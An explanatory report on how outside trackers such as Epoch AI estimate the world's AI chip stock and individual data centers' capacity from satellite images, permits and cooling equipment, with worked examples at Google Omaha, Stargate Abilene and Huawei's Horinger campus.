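# Independent tracking of AI data centers and the world's stock of AI chips

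## What outside trackers count and why

Independent trackers of AI computing power estimate, from outside the companies and governments concerned, how many AI chips exist, where they run and who controls them. These trackers include research institutes, market analysts, journalists and universities. They work mostly from open-source intelligence, which is drawn from information anyone can lawfully obtain or buy, such as satellite images, building permits, company accounts and trade records. By late 2026 one research institute, Epoch AI, had mapped 99 large AI data centers with a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

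An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and, in China, Huawei's Ascend line. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a launch price of $34,000 for the H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship, and a power draw of around 1,000 watts for a single chip at full load, about the same as a microwave oven. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, about half of them Nvidia's.

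An AI data center is a group of buildings full of these chips, packed very tightly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the processors in a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 GPUs, use more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses 10. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and takes the heat to large outdoor chillers or cooling towers, which are easy to see from above. The Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, covers 875 acres and will cost about $32 billion. Nobody can hide a project of that size, though much of what goes on inside can stay private.

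### Why the number matters and why it is partly secret

Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, and a developer's chips can do only a limited number per second. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok 4 model with around 500 trillion trillion operations, on chips equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Running nonstop at peak speed, those chips would need 29 days. Real training runs average well below peak speed, so they take longer. A developer with a tenth of the chips would need almost ten months even at peak speed, and by then its competitors would probably have moved on to newer models.

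The same chips also run finished models for users, which is called inference. According to reported figures used in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between research and inference. An outsider who knows a developer's total computing power therefore knows the most it can use for training and inference combined, but not how much goes to each. The total is also a poor guide to how good the models are. Google DeepMind probably had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) judged in May 2026 that DeepMind trailed both Anthropic and OpenAI at agentic coding, in which a model writes software over many steps with little supervision.

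Companies publish only some of this information. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that chipmakers do not disclose exact sales for most chip types and periods. AMD, for instance, combines revenue from its AI chips and its ordinary server processors in one figure. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has directly disclosed its capacity over several years, and it gave that capacity in gigawatts, without a chip count. Cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon rent chips to AI developers under contracts that often leave outsiders unable to tell who uses a given building.

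The companies seldom explain their silence, but they have an obvious commercial motive. Chip prices vary by customer. Analysts think Microsoft pays about $10,000 for an AMD chip that costs others up to $15,000, and AMD probably wouldn't want other buyers to be able to confirm that. Competitors also want these numbers. An OpenAI memo to investors estimated Anthropic's data-center capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI.

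Governments have a stake in AI chips because a country now needs them to support an AI industry. Several governments also impose requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of computing. A full inventory would show rivals how far ahead or behind a country is, and buyers who got chips illegally have a reason to hide them.

The unlawful trade exists because of US export controls, which require a license to send certain chips to certain countries or buyers. According to Epoch AI, the earliest restrictions on China targeted chipmaking equipment and particular companies, and in October 2022 the United States extended them to advanced AI chips in general. It tightened the rules in 2023 and extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. Later in 2025 it partly loosened the controls. The United States and several allies also restrict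 exports of chipmaking machines and some components, including the fast memory that AI chips need.

### The units

Chips differ so much in strength that a bare count means little. Trackers therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak number of 8-bit operations per second of one Nvidia H100, or 1,979 trillion. (Nvidia's data sheet lists double that figure, for a special case in which the chip can skip part of the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* halves it.) The conversion is:

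H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion

Epoch AI's *FAQ* uses Google's TPUv7 as an example. The chip can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s have a capacity of 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

This unit is convenient but crude, because it leaves out memory and the links between chips. Memory matters a great deal for inference because a chip has to fetch the model's stored numbers repeatedly to write an answer, and if the memory is slow, the arithmetic units stand idle. The links matter because developers spread a large model over many chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that includes both. The choice of measure changes the growth estimate quite a lot. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity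 for agentic inference, the running of models that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

H100e is also based on chips' published speeds. Those for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second depending on the variant, so even a perfect count of those chips would give an uncertain total. The unit also measures what chips could do, regardless of how much their owners use them. Epoch AI says large data centers typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

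The other common measure is power, because outsiders can often estimate a site's electricity supply when they cannot count its chips. IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw. A data center's total power capacity also covers cooling and other overheads, and dividing it by IT power gives the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power needs a supply of 140 megawatts. Operators usually publish a PUE based on energy use over a year, which tends to be lower because it averages the hottest days with cooler ones.

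An estimate can be badly wrong if it confuses IT power with the power supplied to whole facilities. OpenAI did not specify which one its 1.9 gigawatts referred to. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns a 90% probability to IT power, which leads to an estimate of about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. If OpenAI meant facility power, the estimate is just over 1 million.

Trackers give ranges because of doubts like these. A 90% interval is the range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. To get one, Epoch AI repeats a calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input from a plausible range every time, and reports the middle result with the 5th and 95th percentiles. For OpenAI, the interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. It reflects the estimator's uncertainty, so the true value may lie outside it if an assumption behind the calculation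 is wrong. When two companies' intervals overlap, their order may still be much more certain than the overlap suggests, because both estimates may depend on the same uncertain total of Nvidia chips and would then rise or fall together.

### Four quantities that people confuse

News reports often use "how much compute a company has" to mean quite different things. For example, an Nvidia chip at Abilene sits in a data center that Crusoe developed, and OpenAI uses it. Nvidia counts the chip as sold once it has delivered it to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. Epoch AI assigns ownership to the cloud company that provides the chip, which here is Oracle.

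| Quantity | What it covers | Example, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Everything the makers have delivered and booked as revenue | World: about 20 million H100e |
| Chips owned | What one company or country holds, including chips it rents out | Google: about 5 million H100e |
| Chips installed | What is in place at one site | Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana: about 470,000 H100e |
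| Computing power used | What one developer has for research, training and inference, mostly rented in some cases | OpenAI: about 1.7 million H100e |

Chips are sold before they are installed. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install, and by late 2025 it said installation took weeks. If the typical delay is one quarter, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025. If it is two quarters, the figure is 12 million. A company's share depends on which total is used. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e are 9% of the chips sold, 11% of those running if the delay is one quarter, and 14% if it is two. Epoch AI's sales totals also leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's.

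The gap between who owns chips and who uses them is even wider. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google owns about a quarter of the world's total, but it says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and part of the rest goes to uses such as recommending videos and ads. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.6 million H100e of Google's computing power is available to Google DeepMind, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Adding Google's chips to Anthropic's computing power counts some chips twice, because Anthropic rents from Google.

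"Owned" is used loosely here, since outside investors may hold part of a data center or lenders may have a claim on it. Epoch AI warns against using its ownership figures for financial analysis. The figures also don't show where the chips are, because American cloud companies build data centers abroad and Chinese companies can rent capacity outside China. Trackers use customs records to estimate location by country. Based on that evidence, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

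Use is the hardest of the four to determine. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own machines, and it is debatable whether those machines belong in OpenAI's total. Epoch AI leaves them out, but including them could raise that total by up to about a quarter.

### Who does the tracking

Epoch AI publishes more on these questions than any other research institute. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented a free database that used satellite images and permits to track 13 large American sites. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's existing AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

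Research firms such as SemiAnalysis and Omdia study the chip supply chain for clients and publish some of their results. Investigative reporters find sites, contracts and leaked figures. The *New York Times* first alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, and *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025.

University and civic mapping projects mostly track how data centers affect the places around them. *New U.S. Data Center Ecosystem Tracker Brings AI Infrastructure Into View* (Cole, 2026) describes a University of Virginia project that shows data centers alongside information on energy, water, land use, policy and local opposition, with a separate map of Virginia's 133 counties and independent cities.

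These groups rely on one another's work, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. For Huawei's chips, You and colleagues combined volume estimates from outside analysts, including SemiAnalysis, so comparing their total with SemiAnalysis's figures would be only a partly independent check.

Methane leak monitoring is a useful comparison because outsiders there also use satellites to measure what emitters report or omit. The UN Environment Programme, which runs a methane alert system called MARS, has counted for several years how often governments and companies respond, while chip tracking has no similar record.

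## Measuring a data center from satellite images and permits

Epoch AI measures a data center mainly by the heat it has to get rid of. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so an analyst can use the capacity of the outdoor cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers draw, and from that how many chips there are. Permits and company statements provide checks on these estimates. Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, and the Stargate site in Abilene illustrate the method, including one published comparison whose figures are not quite consistent.

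### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually learns that a data center exists from sources such as company announcements, news stories, social media posts or other groups' databases. These leads often give only a town or county, so analysts have to search the area. For Amazon's sites in Mississippi, the lead was Madison County. The analysts searched a large part of the county in Google Earth and found a big patch of freshly cleared land. They concluded that the buildings there were Amazon's because they matched an Amazon data center already identified in Indiana. Analysts sometimes find other data centers during a search, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in New Albany, Ohio. When the images don't help, they use AI tools to search documents for a street address.

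Finding a site without any lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database, warns that images are poorly suited to this kind of search. Data halls and warehouses can look alike from above because both are large buildings with flat, pale roofs.

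Analysts can distinguish data centers from other large buildings by the equipment outside. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones. Backup generators are narrow boxes without fans, in regular rows along the walls. A substation, which brings in power from the grid, usually looks like a gray slab covered with metal frames and transformers. Analysts look for all three because any one of them can mislead. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a substation beside a data hall may serve somebody else, and in China and the United Arab Emirates substations are often inside buildings. A big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

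Epoch AI treats several buildings as one data center if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart and share a chip owner or an operator. It adds a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of being finished.

### Dating the construction

Data centers open in stages over months or years, so a capacity figure means little without a date. Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission, provides frequent free images that show when land was cleared and roofs were built, but they are too coarse to show equipment. Each pixel is 10 meters across, so a cooling-tower fan 5.5 meters wide is only about half a pixel wide. In a paid image with 30-centimeter pixels, the same fan is 18 pixels wide, and an analyst can also count the much smaller fans on a chiller.

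| Imagery | Detail | What an analyst can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (free) | 10 meters per pixel | When crews cleared land, put up buildings and finished roofs |
| Google Earth (free) | Varies; dates are irregular | Building design, layout, past stages of construction |
| Paid satellite images | 50 centimeters or finer | Substations, generators, gas turbines, cooling towers |
| Paid satellite or aerial images | 30 centimeters or finer | The number of fans on each cooling unit |
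| Drone video and thermal images | Depends on the flight | Type of equipment, and whether the site is running |

A recent high-resolution satellite image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so free images are the better choice when they show enough detail and are recent enough.

Even free satellite images can reveal that a company has exaggerated its construction progress. The Federation of American Scientists tracked a 100-megawatt data center that the developer Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed disturbed earth at the site. On April 21, 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end.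 The frame did not appear to be nearing completion until August. The federation acknowledges in its guide that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." But the schedule also slipped. Khazna had first promised a working data center by the third quarter of 2025, and by April it was giving December 2026 as the date for an initial phase.

It is harder to tell when a finished building starts computing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* relied partly on parked vehicles. On September 26, 2025, many cars stood in neat rows beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Epoch AI judged that Building 1 was fully operational, and a few days later the developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase was live. For Building 2, Epoch AI used the completion date in a state filing, December 24, after checking that later images were consistent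 with it.

Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in March 2026, and Epoch AI estimated that they would be running by April 1. On April 22, Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 megawatts were operational, only enough for the first two buildings. Epoch AI moved its estimate for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May and its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. So a building can look finished for weeks or months before it is running, and an outsider may have no way to tell.

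Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* relies on even less evidence. It estimates that Building 1 began operating on April 8, 2024, because the roof had by then been complete for six months and the outdoor equipment had looked complete for five. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* uses better evidence, visible steam, which it treats as clear proof that two buildings were running.

Heat would be a more general sign of activity, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to detect it. The Federation of American Scientists discusses thermal satellites only as a subject for future research. One of them, HotSat-2, went into orbit on March 30, 2026, and can distinguish details about 3.5 meters across. The federation expects warm roofs, chillers and substations to be visible at that resolution, but its guide doesn't test this. It also suggests trying radar, which passes through the clouds that block ordinary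 images but would show the shape of a building and its equipment rather than their heat.

### What permits reveal

Local and state authorities in the United States require permits for large buildings and put many of the documents online. Air-quality permits are the most useful. Nearly every data center has diesel generators for power cuts, and because diesel exhaust pollutes, the operator has to tell the regulator how many engines it wants and how large they are. An application may also give the address, the facility's owner and the number of planned buildings. The application for Abilene's first two buildings includes blueprints.

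Permit records may use unfamiliar names. In Omaha, the applicant is Westwood Solutions LLC, which represents Google, according to city documents described in 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha*. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality lists the Abilene site as the Longhorn Data Center, but its records include coordinates, so anyone can match the file to a satellite image.

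The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025) lists 81 main backup generators and 14 cooling towers in two buildings in Omaha. Cooling towers appear in an air permit because escaping droplets carry dissolved minerals, which count as particle pollution. The regulator estimates this pollution from the amount of water in circulation. Outsiders can also use that amount to estimate how much heat the towers can remove.

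The fact sheet also shows that a permit can allow far more equipment than a site has. Google's 2023 construction permit allowed 176 main generators, but 81 were in place when the state drafted the operating permit in 2025. An analyst who assumed that all the permitted generators had been installed would have counted more than twice as many as existed.

The same documents are valuable as forecasts. In July 2026 the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC* gave notice of 76 more main generators and 24 more cooling towers, two months after a satellite image had shown only empty ground where Buildings 4 and 5 are expected. How much Google will add is less clear. Building 1 has 34 of the larger generators and seven towers. At that rate the new generators would serve about two buildings and the new towers more than three, so either the design has changed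 or some of the towers are for a building that already exists. In Abilene, Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 360-megawatt gas plant five months before the public announcement of Stargate, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a firm that sells data on energy and data center projects.

Adding up the capacity of a data center's backup generators sometimes gives a fairly good estimate of its power, because operators often install enough backup to carry the full load. The Omaha fact sheet lists the engines' fuel intake, which comes to about 590 megawatts of heat with all 81 at full load. Large diesel generators turn roughly 35–40% of this into electricity, or 205 to 235 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate of the two buildings' IT power implies a total of about 190 megawatts at the peak PUE it usually assumes for Google. Operators commonly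 keep spare engines, which could explain a surplus of this size.

The same shortcut, assuming full backup, would have put the Abilene campus's planned power needs at less than a third of the true figure. Cleanview found in permit documents that the initial gas turbines had a combined capacity of 360 megawatts, while the planned campus needs 1,200. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity well below peak power is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers.

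It also matters whether the engines are for backup or are the main power supply. Omaha's permit limits all the generators together to 391,607 gallons of diesel a year, enough for about 27 hours at full load, so they clearly aren't the main supply. At Goodnight, another Texas site that Crusoe is developing, Cleanview obtained documents for a 933-megawatt gas plant that would run two buildings with no connection to the grid, so those buildings could draw no more than the plant's capacity.

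How much analysts can learn from permits depends on local rules. Some American authorities publish little online, and many other countries publish less. Analysts have to work without permits for Chinese sites. Plans can also change after the paperwork is done. For example, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025.

### From cooling equipment to power

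To convert fans into megawatts, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models to them. The models predict how much heat a unit can remove from its type and from visible features: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. Two formulas follow:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

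Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lights. The cooling equipment has to remove this heat too, but not an amount equal to the whole site's power, since part of that power runs the cooling equipment itself. The overhead should therefore lie between 1 and the peak PUE.

The capacity of each unit is the least certain part of the estimate. Specifications suggest that it can be as much as twice or as little as half the predicted value, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, though Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice.

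Epoch AI uses Omaha to check the model. In a close-up of one building it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and it gives their total cooling capacity as 210.5 megawatts. The permit gives a maximum water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 15,000 BTU per hour or 4,396 watts:

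144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 tons × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The two results differ by less than 1%, but the permit covers more equipment than Epoch AI's caption does. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy lists a total of 144,480 gallons per minute for 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two fan sections, and each section circulates 5,160 gallons per minute. Seven towers would circulate 72,240 gallons per minute and remove about 106 megawatts of heat.

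Either the model overestimated these towers twofold, or the caption pairs one building's towers with the capacity of two. The second explanation is much more likely. Epoch AI lists 79 megawatts of IT power for each Omaha building, which is plausible with about 105 megawatts of cooling and makes no sense with 210. If so, the model gives 15.0 megawatts per tower and the permit 15.1, and the close match survives. (Even then, 105 divided by 79 is 1.33, more than the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI normally assumes for Google. It may have allowed for spare towers or for something else particular to the site.)

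The permit figure also gives only an estimate of heat. The convention of 3 gallons per minute assumes that a tower cools the water by 10 degrees Fahrenheit. If Google's towers cooled it by 12 degrees, the same flow would carry away 20% more heat.

Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment throws off an estimate far more than a small error in fan size. When Epoch AI first analyzed Fairwater, it mistook the units outside for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for a building that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for the same fan area. The method doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centers, because they have no obvious fans outside. One of these buildings can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, so Epoch AI has to rely on other evidence.

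### From power to chips

No satellite image shows the chips themselves. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made this objection in late 2024, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts: the number of chips, their type and the power they draw are all hard to extract from images. The objection is right about what a camera can see. Epoch AI's answer is to estimate the power from the cooling equipment and then divide it by the power that each chip needs:

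Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power that the manufacturer specifies for one AI chip. A server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, so the server overhead is the whole server's power divided by the power of its AI chips. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers, such as storage and the wider network. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14, based on expert advice and an Nvidia reference design. For Nvidia's GB200 servers, the two overheads multiply to 1.74, and Epoch AI uses the same combined factor for other makers' servers.

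The last step converts the chip count to H100e by dividing the chips' combined peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵.

One building at Abilene makes a good test, because its chip type is public. It has 103 megawatts of IT power, and Nvidia rates a B200 chip in this kind of server at up to 1,200 watts:

103,000,000 watts ÷ (1,200 watts × 1.74) ≈ 49,300 chips

Crusoe (2025) announced that each building could hold up to 50,000 chips. At 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 49,300 chips equal about 125,000 H100e, and Epoch AI lists 127,000. The agreement mostly shows that the overheads are about right for this design. It is weaker evidence about the overheads in buildings that use other companies' chips, because those estimates are taken from other designs.

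Usually nobody has announced which chips a data center uses. Epoch AI then infers the type from its separate estimates of which chips the owner had bought, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. This gives a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7, for a Google building that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025. The reasoning could be circular, because some of the ownership estimates come from data centers. Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chips, for example, come from its analysis of xAI's sites. Epoch AI says it uses only the ownership figures that don't depend on data centers.

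Satellite images can sometimes help identify the chip type as well. Abilene's third and fourth buildings have the same design as the first two but slightly larger chillers. Epoch AI inferred that these buildings hold the same number of servers as the first two and that each server draws a bit more power, which fits Nvidia's newer B300. The timing also fits, since B300 sales were growing then.

Estimates of a data center's computing capacity depend heavily on which chips the analyst assumes it uses. In the estimates for Google Omaha, every building has 79 megawatts of IT power, but capacity rises from 40,000 H100e in Building 1, which opened in 2024, to 111,000 in Building 3, which opened in 2026, and about 400,000 in a projected fifth building in 2028. This tenfold difference can't be inferred from the cooling equipment. It comes entirely from assumptions about which TPUs Google installs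 and how efficient they are, so an estimate in megawatts is more reliable than the same estimate in H100e.

Epoch AI derives construction costs from power too, at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks. Since the cost is the power estimate multiplied by a constant, it can't be used to check the power estimate independently.

### Six estimates for Abilene

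Abilene is unusually well documented, and Epoch AI found six sources on its power. Some are direct reports of capacity, and others are estimates from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power per building. Epoch AI chose 147 megawatts, which it judged the most trustworthy and consistent value, instead of averaging them.

That choice looks reasonable because it falls between two simple estimates based on company statements. Crusoe put the power capacity of the eight-building campus at 1.2 gigawatts, or 150 megawatts per building. It also reported 103 megawatts of IT power for each building. Multiplying that by 1.4, Epoch AI's usual peak PUE, gives 144 megawatts, the value Epoch AI's database now implies for each of the first two buildings.

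The peak PUE is uncertain. *Powering progress* (Chan, 2025), an account of Crusoe's annual impact report, gives a target PUE of 1.2 to 1.3 for the company's data centers. Multiplying 103 megawatts by that target gives 124 to 134 megawatts per building, less than any of the six estimates. But companies generally set such targets for a yearly average, so a higher peak PUE is plausible.

Crusoe's announcement also appears to mix two measures of power. It put the first two buildings at "200+ megawatts" and all eight at 1.2 gigawatts. If both figures measured the same thing, the other six would need about 167 megawatts each, although the buildings have nearly the same design. The figures make sense if the 200 megawatts are IT power and the 1.2 gigawatts are total power. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk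 told investors in September 2026 that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts between them. That works out to exactly 103 megawatts each, which fits this reading.

Crusoe built the site and Oracle is its customer, so both numbers probably come from the same design. Their match is reassuring, but it isn't an independent measurement. Counting the chillers, which anyone can do from overhead images, is a better check on whether the companies built what they announced.

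Satellite images and permits don't show who runs their models on the chips. Epoch AI labels its identification of each user "confident," "likely" or "speculative." It labels OpenAI's use of Abilene "confident" and Google DeepMind's use of Omaha "speculative." In one version of the database, 71 of 96 data centers had a named user.

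## Estimating a Chinese data center: Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has a data center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates the campus's computing capacity at 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. It used the same cooling model as for Omaha and Abilene, but it had no American-style air permit to check the model against and had to infer both the number and the type of chips. Even the top of the range is about an eighth of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

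### Deciding which buildings to count

The campus has West, South and North zones. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found nearly identical three-story buildings in all of them, so they couldn't tell from a building's shape whether it held AI chips. The cooling equipment on the roofs was more useful. In an image from August 18, 2026, two buildings in the South zone have many cooling towers and chillers. Of two buildings in the North zone, one has three cooling towers and several small chillers, and the other has no cooling equipment that the analysts could make out. They concluded that the North zone probably doesn't house powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate.

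The reasoning is sound, because a hall full of AI servers would overheat without a lot of cooling. A design manual from Huawei for its modular AI data centers shows cooling towers next to halls with racks of 50 to 132 kilowatts. The main risk is that towers can be installed late. Building 4 in the South zone was structurally complete in February 2025 but still lacked several towers, which crews had added by March 2026. The North roofs had not changed for at least six months, which makes a late addition there less likely but doesn't rule it out.

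That left four buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Because the halls may not be full, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. This reduces the total to 216 megawatts, of which 170 are in the three buildings that were already running.

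| Building | Running from | Main evidence | IT power | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | Moving fans, later water vapor | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | Moving fans, parked cars | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | Moving fans | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (estimate) | Local government notice | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |

Satellite images can show that a fan is moving because many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment. If a fan blade turns in between, it appears in a different place in each color, and the combined picture shows colored "ghosts" around the fan. Ghosts on a cooling tower show that the tower is switched on, but they are weak evidence of how many servers are working below it. Water vapor is better evidence because producing it takes heat, but Epoch AI lists it only for Building 1.

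Building 5 accounts for about half of the operating capacity, and Epoch AI judged it to be running because it looked complete and some of its fans were moving in the August image. Two buildings at Abilene also looked finished, but Epoch AI had to postpone its dates for them after Oracle posted how much power was operational. If Building 5's fans were moving only for a cooling test, the campus had about 41,000 H100e operating in August, half the published figure.

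Epoch AI based its date for Building 2 on a local government announcement, which reported a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026, and added three months for installing the servers. Public records do exist for Chinese sites, but this one doesn't describe the equipment.

### From megawatts to chips

Huawei's documents indicate that the campus uses "hypernode" servers, which link hundreds of chips closely enough to work as one machine. Nobody has announced the chip type, so Cottier and Bye inferred it from Huawei's estimated sales, as Epoch AI usually does in such cases. Using a four-month lag, they estimated that Building 1 got mostly Ascend 910Cs with some older 910Bs, and that the later buildings got only 910Cs. The three running buildings would then hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

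Disclosures from Huawei put the 910C at about 0.76 H100e. For the 910B, the Epoch AI data in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article, imply about 0.34. The conversion is then:

105,000 × 0.76 = 79,800 H100e

8,000 × 0.34 ≈ 2,700 H100e

Total ≈ 82,500 H100e

This is about 2% more than the published 81,000. Rounding could explain the difference, and it is tiny compared with the interval.

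The estimate of 113,000 chips is also consistent with the power Huawei's hardware needs. A CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system with 384 of these processors, draws around 559 kilowatts at peak, according to Tom's Hardware, or 1,456 watts per chip. At that rate, 170 megawatts would run about 117,000 chips, or 102,000 if storage and the wider network take another 14%, as Epoch AI usually assumes. The estimate falls between these two numbers, so the division was reasonable, but this doesn't confirm the 170-megawatt figure, which both calculations assume.

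The cooling model probably widens the interval most. Product specifications allow a cooling unit's capacity to be as low as half or as high as twice the predicted value. If all of Horinger's units were at one of these extremes, the estimate would be about 40,000 or 162,000 H100e, which is roughly the range of the published interval. An error that large is unlikely, but the nearly identical buildings probably use much the same cooling equipment, so a mistake about one tower would repeat on every roof instead of averaging out. In Omaha, the permit's water flow provided a check on the cooling model.

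The estimate also depends on the occupancy rate, which is an average for a whole district where Huawei is only one of the operators. A photograph in Global Times' *A glimpse of Horinger data center cluster in N China* (2023), for example, shows a China Telecom facility in the same cluster. A new AI building could easily be emptier than the average, but a flagship site in a country short of AI chips could be fuller.

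The four-month lag matters much less. A longer lag would mean more 910Bs in Building 1, but that building has less than a quarter of the operating capacity.

Cottier and Bye also compared their result with Huawei's total sales. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have used 11% of the 910C stock by August, which is plausible for one of the company's main sites. This check would catch a gross error, such as a campus that needed more chips than Huawei had made. It can't narrow the interval, because a capacity of 141,000 H100e would require only about a fifth of the 910Cs, which is also possible. The check isn't fully independent either, because Epoch AI used the same sales estimates to decide which chips to assign to the buildings.

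### How far the result could move

Cottier and Bye estimate that Colossus 2 has a capacity of roughly 1.1 million H100e, about 14 times Horinger's, which makes Horinger about 7% of its size. The table shows how that share changes if some of the assumptions are wrong. Every row except the published estimate is a simple rescaling of Epoch AI's figures.

| Assumption | Horinger's capacity | Share of Colossus 2 |
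|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 81,000 H100e | 7% |
| Building 5 not running | 41,000 H100e | 4% |
| Racks half full | 53,000 H100e | 5% |
| Racks completely full | 107,000 H100e | 9% |
| Nvidia B200s in place of Ascends | 210,000 H100e | 18% |

The estimate depends most on the type of chip, because Huawei's chips need so much power for the computing they provide. One Abilene building provides about 127,000 H100e with 103 megawatts, while Horinger provides 81,000 with 170. If Horinger were full of Nvidia B200s, it would have about 2.6 times the estimated capacity, which is well above the published interval but still less than a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. Nothing suggests that it is. Huawei has good reason to use its own chips on its own campus, and its documents describe its own servers.

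More 910Bs would not change the result much, because the 910C is essentially two 910B processors in one package, so about twice as many 910Bs might run on the same power.

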